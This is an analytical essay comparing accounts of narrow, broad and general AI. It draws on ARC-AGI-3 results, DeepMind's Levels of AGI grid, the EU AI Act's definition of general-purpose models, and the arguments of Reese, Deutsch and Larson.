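The two setups for ARC-AGI-3 differ in what a model can keep between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it selects. In the other, software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Saving the reasoning makes a large difference. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% without it and 97.5% with it, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% without it, according to Faisal. OpenAI had already found the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it leaves out company-specific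 settings to keep comparisons fair.

The standard setup may well be fairer for comparing models, but the higher scores are more relevant to whether an AI system can handle unfamiliar games. People playing a new game also remember the reasoning behind their earlier moves, and nobody would test them without that memory.

The record on the standard setup was 7.8% in July 2026, until Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, The Decoder reported. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by early September. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Counting actions is closer to the formula than measuring the percentage of puzzles solved, because each action gives the player more experience of the game.

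The scores may still reflect more than the ability to handle novelty. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the previous year's contest, concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by how much relevant knowledge they had. It also warned that knowledge of a benchmark could leak into models in new ways. The report came out before the high scores on ARC-AGI-3, so it does not show how those models succeed. But ARC Prize lets anyone play some of the games online, so developers know what kind of game to expect even if they have never seen the ones in the test.

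Contest entries show more clearly how much developers contribute, because the winners publish their methods. In the ARC Prize contest, systems run without internet access on limited hardware. The top score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was 24.0% in 2025, according to ARC Prize, and 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The entry tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files that it can consult later. Its weights do not change in response to the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in its files and its current context.

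This is a clear case of a system learning a task during the test. But Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, with no single decisive component. Under developer-aware generalization, the knowledge people put into those choices counts as priors, even though the entry had no advance knowledge of any particular game.

Much smaller systems show the difference between skill and efficiency. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, less than half of what the leading models score, and only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. But it started with no text, no photographs and no knowledge of other games, so its priors were much lower. Like the invented Learner, it achieved a lot relative to what it started with. Nobody can calculate whether it would beat GPT-6.2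 on Chollet's formula, and its range is far narrower because it can only do ARC puzzles.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost beside the score because the foundation considers efficiency part of intelligence. GPT-6 Astra's run of ARC-AGI-3 with saved reasoning cost about $19,000, according to the foundation. Chollet's formula counts information rather than computing power or money, though he mentioned efficiency in computing, time and energy as possible additions.

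The results are strong evidence that AI has moved beyond where Chollet placed it in 2019. A system that works out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games, often in fewer moves than a person, is handling situations that its creators could not have anticipated in detail. This fits his description of broad generalization, at least for abstract puzzles and games. The results do not establish extreme generalization, because the tests cover a small part of what people can learn. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas, and plans to release it in early 2027.

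### Other accounts of the middle tier

*Toward a Broad AI* (Hochreiter, 2022) builds on Chollet's work and uses a version of his layered model. It lists four ways in which a broad AI should considerably surpass the narrow systems then in use: knowledge transfer and interaction, adaptability and robustness, abstraction and advanced reasoning, and efficiency. Unlike IBM's longer lists, this one omits explainability.

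One route to adaptability is few-shot learning, or learning a task from a few examples, which IBM also wanted. Another is to train on large collections of images and text without labels for each task. Hochreiter's example is CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with written descriptions. It could then sort pictures into new categories using descriptions of those categories, with no further training. He also wanted systems to use relevant memories when processing each new input, as people do when they see something familiar.

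Hochreiter defines a broad AI as a system that successfully performs "any cognitive task" by using its perception, experience and skills. Taken literally, this definition describes a general AI and leaves no room for a tier above it. His four properties are more useful for identifying a middle tier, because a system can transfer knowledge and adapt much better than a cat-and-dog classifier and still fail at many things that people can learn. But he does not specify how much better it has to be.

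Like Cox at IBM, Hochreiter thought the most promising route was to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support this view. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. However, the model produced these symbolic descriptions itself, whereas Hochreiter had in mind a system designed to combine the two kinds of method.

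*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), a survey about the automation of work, gave an earlier account of the middle tier. It defined narrow systems as those that people create for one task or class of tasks, and a "broadly capable system" as a single algorithm that can do a wide variety of tasks. The second definition doesn't require the tasks to be new, so it is closer to IBM's than to Chollet's. Its main contribution is to require a single algorithm, which excludes the chess, translation and X-ray product.

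However, "single algorithm" is ambiguous. One learning algorithm can train separate networks for chess and Go, which makes the algorithm broad even though each network is narrow and can play only its own game. The definition fits a middle tier better if "single" refers to the finished system that people use.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the distinction in their 2018 survey. They contacted 406 people at three AI conferences, and 164 completed it. They asked when AI systems could together match or exceed a typical person at 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and when a single broadly capable system could. The median answers for a 50% chance were 25 years for the systems together and 32.5 years for the single system. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years.

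The respondents expected a collection of narrow systems to reach 90% sooner than a single broad one, but the median gap disappeared at 99%. This is possibly because the last few tasks are so unlike one another that building a separate system for each would be no easier than building a single general one, though the survey did not test this. When the researchers combined the answers by a different method, a gap of about six years remained even at 99%. The forecasts therefore show what experts expected in 2018 but are weak evidence about how narrow and general AI are related.

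In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) proposes measuring human intervention by counting hyperparameters, instead of counting tasks. Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose so that a system will learn well, such as the number of layers in a network or how much its weights change at each training step. Kriuk distinguishes four stages. Narrow systems have many such settings. Automated systems tune some of them, but with methods that have settings of their own. Adaptive systems need none and still perform competitively across diverse tasks. General systems also form their own goals. Kriuk acknowledges that no fully adaptive system exists yet.

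Kriuk disputes the idea that training larger models on more data will be enough to produce general AI. He argues that a bridge between narrow and general AI would need to cover many tasks, adapt without human retuning, and change its own structure. He agrees that large models are extremely successful at covering many tasks. He considers them only partly successful at adapting, because someone still has to choose a model's instructions, its extra training or the documents it should consult. He sees almost no progress towards models that change their own structure. A language model with 70 billion weights, for example, keeps the same structure even when a decision tree, a series of simple yes-or-no questions, would suit the problem better.

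The last objection now matters much less in practice, because a general-purpose agent can write a short program that trains a decision tree on the user's data and then use that tree. Kriuk is right that the agent's own network stays the same, but the user still gets the method that suits the problem. Frieder's contest entry supports Kriuk's broader point better, since people made many design choices to get a high score from an existing model.

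Counting settings is also more practical, because anyone can do it, whereas nobody can compute Chollet's priors. But the count treats very different kinds of help alike. A developer who spends months adjusting a network for one factory is doing part of the system's learning for it. A user who writes "sort these invoices by date" is only specifying the task, yet Kriuk counts the choice of a prompt as another setting. A new employee would need the same instruction, and no one would conclude that the employee's intelligence is narrow.

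## Grading generality, and where the law draws a line

Chollet's degrees of generalization are one way to grade generality. A better-known scheme comes from Google DeepMind and was co-written by Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI years before he co-founded DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems on a grid.

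### The Levels of AGI grid

The rows of the grid are levels of performance compared with people. The columns divide systems into narrow ones, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
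| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
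| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | None; this would be superintelligence |

From Level 2 up, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and so placed them at Level 1.

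The models of late 2026 are far stronger, but assigning them a row requires settling two questions that Morris and colleagues left open: which tasks count, and what share of them a system must master. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, a model does at least as well as an unskilled person on 95, reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 80, and reaches the 90th on 55. If "most" means more than half, this model is an Expert AGI. If it means three-quarters, the model is a Competent AGI, and if it means 90%, it is only an Emerging one. Morris and colleagues declined to name a figure, but they expected the right share to be very high, though below 100%, because people are generally intelligent despite having uneven abilities.

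Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, so the choice of level can change which of two systems is more general. Suppose a second model reaches the 50th percentile on 70 tasks and the 90th on 65. The first model is more general if the target is competence (80 tasks against 70), but the second is more general if the target is expertise (65 against 55). A shared scale for narrow and general AI therefore needs a fixed target or a rule for combining results at different targets, as in the capability indices that merge many test scores into one number. How often such reversals happen depends on whether AI abilities tend to rise together.

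Google DeepMind has since worked on which tasks count. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. A list of abilities makes testing more systematic, but someone still has to decide how many a system can lack and still count as general.

Unlike IBM's scheme, the grid does not require a general AI to be autonomous. Morris and colleagues give autonomy its own scale, which runs from a person doing everything to an AI acting alone. They point out that developers could build an AGI and choose not to let it act on its own. The grid also doesn't require a system to work in any particular way internally, because Morris and colleagues wanted to define AGI by what it can do.

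### Five grades of generality

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, called it a valuable starting point but objected that generality is a matter of degree. They argued that people need to know how narrow or general a system is to forecast its impact. The objection is a fair criticism of the grid's columns, but less so of the definition behind them, which treats generality as a range of tasks that can be larger or smaller.

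Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five grades, plus a zero grade for a system that cannot do any task:

| Grade | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks with a common structure | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in different domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
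| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | The entire suite of human cognitive tasks | None |

These grades separate systems that the grid groups together. Morris and colleagues would classify even a fully self-driving car as narrow, like a chess engine, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the car one grade higher. IBM's broad tier corresponds roughly to G.3 and G.4. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already made a smaller change in the same direction by adding an "intermediate state" to the grid between competent narrow AI and competent AGI.

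Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade autonomy, the complexity of a system's goals, and its power to affect its surroundings. They give the Waymo car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, and ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. These scores are their judgments, not measurements, but the car is another example, like the Roomba, of autonomy without much breadth.

The five grades are weak because they do not specify how well a system must do its tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a G.3 for operating successfully in several domains, although Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 at about the level of an unskilled person on most tasks. The higher grades also do not require transfer. The imagined product combining a chess engine, a translation program and an X-ray reader would probably earn a G.3 because it works in domains that need different abilities, even though none of its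 parts helps another. Combining the parts would not raise its score on Chollet's measure.

### Switches, ladders and matrices

How much detail a classification needs depends on its purpose. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) reviewed how organizations decide which systems their AI rules should cover. They judged each classification by whether it fits its purpose, is simple to apply, and stays usable as technology changes.

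A binary test classifies a system by whether it meets a short list of requirements. Staff without technical training can apply it, but a cutoff on a continuous range tends to include too much or too little.

A ladder sorts systems into ranked levels, which in the review are levels of risk. For example, Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels, from applications that need no special measures to applications that the state should ban completely or in part. Such a ladder can outlast changes in technology because it depends on the harm a system could do, but somebody has to assess that harm for every use.

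A matrix records several properties separately. The OECD's framework, for instance, covers the context of use, the data, the model, and the task and output. A matrix gives the fullest picture, but it takes a lot of staff time and quickly goes out of date as technical categories change.

The terms "narrow" and "general" divide AI systems into two classes. IBM's three tiers seem to rank systems by breadth rather than risk, but Gil's criteria include explainability, types of data and autonomy, which can vary independently. That is why the general-purpose agent of late 2026 met criteria from all three tiers and had no clear place. A matrix that recorded each criterion separately would solve that problem, but it would not give people the short answer that made the three tiers attractive.

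Mökander and colleagues note that a switch is a ladder with two levels, and a ladder is a matrix with one dimension. One can therefore derive a simpler classification from a detailed one by discarding information, but not the reverse. For example, someone who knows only that a system is "narrow" cannot tell whether it is a chess engine or a self-driving car.

They also observe that requirements about what a system can do last longer than requirements about its design. Cox's use of "narrow" for all of deep learning, for example, was reasonable in 2019, when nearly every such system did one kind of task. But general-purpose models are also deep learning, so under the same usage GPT-6 Astra would now count as narrow because of how it works, regardless of what it can do.

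### The European Union's yes-or-no category

Courts need to know whether a law applies to a particular system, so legislators often have to set a cutoff for a property that varies by degree. The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, does this for general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose AI models by capability. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal was based on risk, and Parliament and the member states' governments later added the chapter on general-purpose models.

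Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the model is put on the market, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

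A company cannot tell from these words how wide the range of tasks must be. The European Commission acknowledges this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and considers a precise list of abilities and tasks unworkable because general-purpose models vary so much. Instead, it offers a rule of thumb that a model is presumably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) to train it and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

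The amount of computation has little to do with breadth in itself. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" and chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. It combines the number of weights and the amount of training data in one figure. By a common approximation, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training text:

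operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with one billion weights would therefore pass 10²³ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion weights after about 1.7 trillion. The one-billion figure comes from the Act's preamble, which suggests treating models of at least that size as general if they were trained on a large amount of data.

Specifying types of output is a more direct attempt to capture breadth. A model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because a model that can draw almost anything on request can serve many purposes.

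Passing both parts of the test does not settle the matter. If a model passes but can do only a narrow set of tasks, it is not general-purpose. If a model fails but can in fact do a wide range of tasks competently, it is. The guidelines illustrate this with invented models, most of which took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold:

| What the model does | More than 10²³ operations? | Passes on output? | General-purpose? |
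|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on varied text | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Generates text but cannot do a wide range of tasks | No (10²²) | Yes | No |
| Only transcribes speech | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only reads text aloud | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only increases the resolution of images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only fills in missing parts of images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only generates music with lyrics | Yes | Yes | No |
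| Only generates sound effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only plays chess or video games | Yes | No | No |
| Only models weather or physical systems | Yes | No | No |

Seven of these models pass both parts of the test, but six of them are still too narrow. The two parts therefore only predict generality, and someone still has to examine what the model can do. These results don't show that the test usually fails, because the Commission chose difficult cases and describes such exceptions as rare. The guidelines also apply the output test more loosely than its wording suggests. It refers to turning text into images, but the guidelines count the resolution model as passing simply because it generates images.

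"Levels of AGI" classifies DALL-E 2 as an Expert Narrow AI and treats making pictures as one kind of task. The Commission's guidelines conflict with this by treating the variety of pictures as a variety of tasks. Under the guidelines, a text-to-image model above the computing threshold is presumably general-purpose.

The Act's category is also far from general AI, since a language model with only a few billion weights can qualify. In IBM's terms, the legal line is much closer to the boundary between narrow and broad AI than to the one between broad and general AI.

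### What depends on the legal category

Companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Some open-source models are exempt from part of this. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". This puts the model in a higher tier, where its provider must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

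Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company near the line has good reason to follow them.

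The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on July 27, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendment mainly postpones the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The law firm DLA Piper reports that the rules for general-purpose models remain in place. But the amendment clarifies who supervises an AI system when the same company provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

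### What cut-offs and scales can prove

The legal category is not evidence that general-purpose models and narrow models are different kinds of thing, because a cut-off can be useful without marking a natural boundary. Many cars show an ice warning when the air outside falls to about 3 °C. Nothing happens to water at that temperature, but manufacturers chose it because drivers need some notice before water freezes at 0 °C. Someone would have to study water, not just the scale on a thermometer, to find out which of the two temperatures marks a change in it.

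The Commission raised its threshold from 10²² operations in the consultation draft to 10²³, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission explains that several of its earlier reference models came from universities and research non-profits, and that it decided these were not typical of the models the law should cover. It moved the threshold because of whom it wanted to regulate, not because researchers had found that models change in some way at 10²³. A real boundary between narrow and general AI could still exist somewhere else, but the legal category is not evidence for one.

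The opposite mistake is to treat a graded scale as evidence that narrow and general systems developed along the same path. The Levels of AGI grid places Deep Blue at Level 4 and Stockfish at Level 5, both in the narrow column. Decades of improvement made chess programs stronger but not more general. ChatGPT, which did not develop from a chess engine, is at Level 1 in the general column. Because the grid records only what each system can do, it would look the same if general systems had developed from narrow ones, and it cannot establish that the two share a mechanism.

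Morris and colleagues refer to a "path to AGI" in their paper's title, and they compare their levels to the standard levels of driving automation, which run from a car with one automated aid, such as cruise control, to a car that never needs a driver. That order is sensible whether engineers can build the driverless car by improving cruise control or have to start again with a different design.

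## The argument that narrow and general AI are unrelated technologies

In his 2019 Voices in AI interview with Cox, Byron Reese said that narrow and general AI are not on a continuum and are "actually unrelated technologies". He doubted that a narrow system could keep getting a little better until it could compose a musical like *Hamilton*.

Reese added to the argument in a one-minute broadcast for Gigaom, the technology research company he ran, and in an article for VentureBeat. Taken together, his case has four premises:

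1. Narrow AI finds patterns in data about the past and uses them to make predictions, so it works only where the future resembles the past.
2. If someone bolted 10,000 narrow systems together, the result still could not do a 10,001st task untaught, as a person often can.
3. Nobody knows how general intelligence works or how to build it.
4. General intelligence may require consciousness, and there is little reason to think that computers can have it.

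Reese concludes that general AI is different from narrow AI, not a more mature version of it. On this view, the two share neither a path of development nor a mechanism, though they could still be measured on the same scale, as candles and LEDs can.

He also doubts that anyone will build a machine as intelligent as a person. In an interview with Foerch in *How AI Will Make Everybody—and Everything—Smarter*, he said that a line drawn from the abacus to the calculator to the iPhone would never reach a human being. This doubt is separate from the claim that narrow and general AI are unrelated, and neither implies the other. General AI could be possible, for example, and still have nothing to do with today's systems.

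### How far Cox agreed

Cox compared the AI of the time to climbing a mountain to get closer to the moon. He described a system that wrote captions for photographs and did very well on pictures like those in its training data. But it might describe an airplane about to crash as an airplane on the tarmac at an airport, or a family fleeing their home on a flooding beach as a family standing on a beach. Cox said that such a system had learned correlations between images and captions without a deep understanding of either. He took this to be Reese's main point and agreed with it "at least in part". Later in the interview he made the same criticism of the classifiers that mistook the fur-covered teacup for a teddy bear.

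Both examples come from supervised learning, in which a model learns one task from labeled data. They are good evidence that this method, as researchers used it in 2019, often picked up superficial patterns, but weak evidence that general intelligence needs an unrelated technology. Cox did not think it needed one, and he wanted to keep neural networks as one part of a better system.

Cox had also begun the interview by defining intelligence in a way that doesn't fit Reese's contrast. He said an intelligent organism takes in information, builds models of what will happen next, and acts on its predictions to reach its goals. He expected this modeling to extend from objects to people, so that a system able to predict how something moves when pushed might later predict how a person will react. If he is right, every kind of intelligence involves prediction from experience, which the captioning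 system did badly.

### Learning from the past

Reese wrote that narrow AI can identify cats and play chess because cats and chess do not change "on an elemental level" from day to day. Chess positions vary, but an engine can handle new ones because the rules and many of the things that make a position strong stay the same. Even a narrow system can therefore cope with a future that looks different from the past, as long as the pattern it has learned still holds.

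People depend on lasting patterns too, though an example from David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, seems to show otherwise. For thousands of days he saw calendars on which the year began with "19", yet was not surprised when it began with "20". He thinks this shows that people do not form theories by assuming the future will be like the past.

Participants in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about what the example proves. One pointed out that a program given only the years 1990 to 1999 has no basis for predicting anything except another "19". A program given every year from 1900 can learn that 0 follows 9 and that the digit to the left then goes up by one. It can therefore predict 2000, although a return to 1900 would also fit its data. Someone who learned arithmetic at school can rule out 1900, but that knowledge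 also comes from past experience.

Another participant replied that more data of the same kind does not help. A program that checked the calendar every second instead of every day would have 86,400 times as many observations but would be no better at predicting what follows 1999. Every statistical method rests on assumptions and fails when those assumptions do not hold. This is correct, but people also have serious trouble when the future is unlike anything they know.

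The difference Reese noticed is better described as one of abstraction. The captioning system had apparently learned that pictures of airplanes usually show airports. A person looking at the same photograph knows that an airplane at that angle and height is going to hit the ground. This knowledge also came from the past, but it applies to far more situations. A more abstract pattern may be much harder to learn, and may require a different system design. Reese would need evidence of this, because the fact that narrow AI learns from past data does not establish it.

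### Ignorance and consciousness

Reese asked most of his podcast guests whether general AI is possible, and all but four of more than a hundred said yes. When he asked how long it would take, their answers ranged from five years to 500. He says the estimates vary so widely because nobody knows how to build general intelligence, so one person's guess is as good as another's.

This is a good reason to distrust the forecasts, but it can't show that general intelligence is unrelated to narrow AI. Before 1752, nobody had established what lightning was. That ignorance was no reason to think lightning was unrelated to the sparks people got by rubbing glass, or to be sure that the two were the same. Experiments that year showed that both were electrical.

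Cox admitted that researchers did not fully understand narrow systems either. If nobody can explain either mechanism in detail, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the two have nothing in common.

Reese is more tentative about consciousness, writing only that general intelligence "might well require" it. A thermometer can give the right temperature without feeling warmth, and he sees little reason to think a computer can feel anything either. To connect consciousness with breadth, he would need to name an ability that a machine could not have without being conscious.

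The two abilities Reese suggested to Cox were shifting attention from one part of a scene to another and working out what someone else believes. Psychologists test the second by hiding an object in a drawer while a child's father isn't looking. Beyond a certain age, children realize that their father will be wrong about where it is. But Reese added that programmers could more or less fake both abilities in code. A faked ability that works every time is as good as a real one for doing many tasks.

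Deutsch gives the idea slightly more support. He said on Sana's 2025 podcast *The beginning of infinity* that he would be very surprised if creativity and consciousness turned out to be independent, because they seem to have evolved at the same time. He also said nobody will be able to tell until there is a theory of general intelligence.

### The 10,001st task

The premise about combining systems is the most useful of the four because it makes a testable prediction. In the Gigaom broadcast, Reese described IBM's Watson, which beat the champion Ken Jennings at *Jeopardy!*, as several narrow AIs in one package. He expected developers to keep adding abilities, so that a robot that vacuums might later learn to sweep and then to wash windows. But he thought it would never become generally intelligent, because each new chore would need its own training, whereas a person who knows 10,000 things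 can often work out the next one alone.

Whether the prediction is right depends on how the parts are joined. It is almost certainly right if they stay completely separate. The imagined chess, translation and X-ray product will never play checkers unless its maker adds a checkers program.

A collection of narrow programs can do some tasks that nobody built it for if one program can use another's output. Translating between any two of 100 languages, for example, involves 9,900 directions, such as Swahili to Finnish. A company could cover them all with 198 programs, one into English and one out of English for each of the other 99 languages. Running two programs in a row would handle the 9,702 directions that have no program of their own. Something would still have to choose the right pair of programs, and the collection could only do tasks that break down into steps it already has, so it could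 not learn an unfamiliar board game from its rules.

Developers can also train a single network on all 10,000 tasks. It then uses the same weights for every task, so what it learns from one can help with another. Reese's argument about separate systems does not cover this case. General-purpose models are built this way, and they have done many tasks that nobody trained them for individually. How far they can go beyond their training is an empirical question.

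Reese's explanation of the human advantage also fits badly with the word "unrelated". He said that people derive what they need for the 10,001st task from all their other skills. In the interview with Cox, his example was a toddler who has seen four pictures of cats and then calls a Manx a cat without a tail, although nobody ever mentioned that such cats exist. In this account, general intelligence depends on earlier learning and adds a way of reusing it. Reese said that general intelligence must be "more than" a set of narrow intelligences. That may well be true, but the two could still be related, just as a car is more than an engine but the technologies are related.

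### Deutsch's argument from explanation

Deutsch's version of the argument is stronger because it does not depend on people being something other than machines. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that general AI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and that game-playing systems, search engines and chatbots are programs of an unrelated kind.

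Deutsch takes his account of how people create explanations from the philosopher Karl Popper. People guess, then look for what is wrong with the guess. Popper called these steps conjecture and criticism. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies this to early humans learning to make fire. Someone who watches another person cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for. Without that guess, the learner could not tell which movements matter and which are accidental.

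Explanations also let people skip steps. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), Deutsch says that biological evolution can only make small changes, and every intermediate animal has to survive. It could not produce a defense against asteroids, because they strike so rarely that a slightly better defense would not benefit an animal. An engineer, by contrast, can think of a completely different tail for an airplane and find the flaw in the idea before building anything.

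Deutsch's main evidence that AI is not moving toward general AI is chess. He argues that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the program's attention more narrowly to lines of play likely to lead to a win. A general AI could choose to lose, play the most interesting move, or invent a new game. A chess program cannot consider these options, and Deutsch says this is what makes it good at chess. He therefore sees no point in giving AI systems more and more predetermined functions in the hope that they will add up to generality. His argument supports Reese's claim about the 10,001st task because it implies that designers make each function work by excluding everything else.

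Large language models did not change his mind. On the Sana podcast he said that they had roughly doubled his writing speed and were going in a great direction, but one "almost the opposite" of general AI. Gustav Söderström of Spotify, one of the hosts, objected that these models produce much the same output as people do and that their networks are loosely modeled on biological neurons. He thought the simplest explanation was that they work as people do.

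Deutsch replied that people also do many things without creativity. Adding 357 to 753 in one's head is mindless, whereas a gardener keeps revising the idea of the garden while working on it. He was right to resist Söderström's inference, because similar output does not prove a similar mechanism. But the arithmetic example shows that one mind can combine routine and creative processes, so a general AI might well contain much of what narrow systems already do.

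Another reply to Deutsch comes from his own account of human origins. He thinks creativity evolved because it helped people to pick up complicated behavior from one another, and that they rarely used it to invent anything until much later. If so, small changes selected only for survival and reproduction led from animals that could not explain anything to people who can. Deutsch objects that trying to repeat this in a simulation would be immoral, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering, but an immoral attempt could still succeed. Narrow and general AI could therefore share a path of development even if creating explanations is a completely different process from playing chess.

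Deutsch also argues that because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information needed to do so must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. He concludes that a single idea may be all that is missing. A participant in the LessWrong discussion replied that general intelligence may need four components, of which chimpanzees have three. The fourth could be small and still be useless without the others. If today's AI already has some of the other three, progress on it has also been progress toward general AI. That would contradict Deutsch's view, which Siskin summarizes in *Knowledge Creation and AI* as "progress in AI is not progress in AGI".

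The chess example has also become less representative. Developers made chess engines stronger by limiting what they consider, but they made language models stronger by training them on text about nearly everything. The training objective, predicting the next word, is still fixed, but a fixed objective doesn't necessarily produce narrow behavior, as human evolution shows.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel questioned whether explanation is an all-or-nothing ability. He told Deutsch that between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey and could not do things like find the expiry date on a driver's license. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch allows only for differences in speed and memory, which he thinks technology can make up for. That answer protects his theory, but it means that a poor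 test result cannot show that a person lacks the ability to explain, and it is then unclear how one could show that an AI system lacks it.

Deutsch has nevertheless accepted that a language model could turn out to be a general intelligence. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Altman asked whether that would be enough to convince him. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. His answer is hard to fit with the view that such models are nearly the opposite of general intelligence.

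The Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 meets part of this standard. Deutsch told Naval that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as knowledge of physics, so he cannot easily dismiss a new proof as only mathematics. But mathematicians had chosen the problem, and he gives great weight to that choice. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". His definition of general AI, like Cox's, is more demanding than the usual one because it requires a machine to choose its own goals.

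### Larson on "wide AI" and Heimann on the "false continuum"

Erik Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), bases his argument on how engineers build AI systems. In Mind Matters' *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance*, he describes two steps every system requires. Engineers first find a representation, which puts the problem into a form a computer can handle. Then they write a specification, a finite series of operations on that representation. Deep Blue represented chess as a branching tree of moves and searched it for the best one. A language model represents text as tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. Larson thinks that completing these steps already narrows the problem.

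By 2025 Larson accepted that language models were much broader than Deep Blue, and he called them "wide AI". This category is roughly IBM's broad tier, but he does not see it as a step toward general AI. He attributes the models' breadth to the scale of their training data and calls them "induction engines, not minds". He points to their invented facts and fragile reasoning as signs that they remain narrow underneath.

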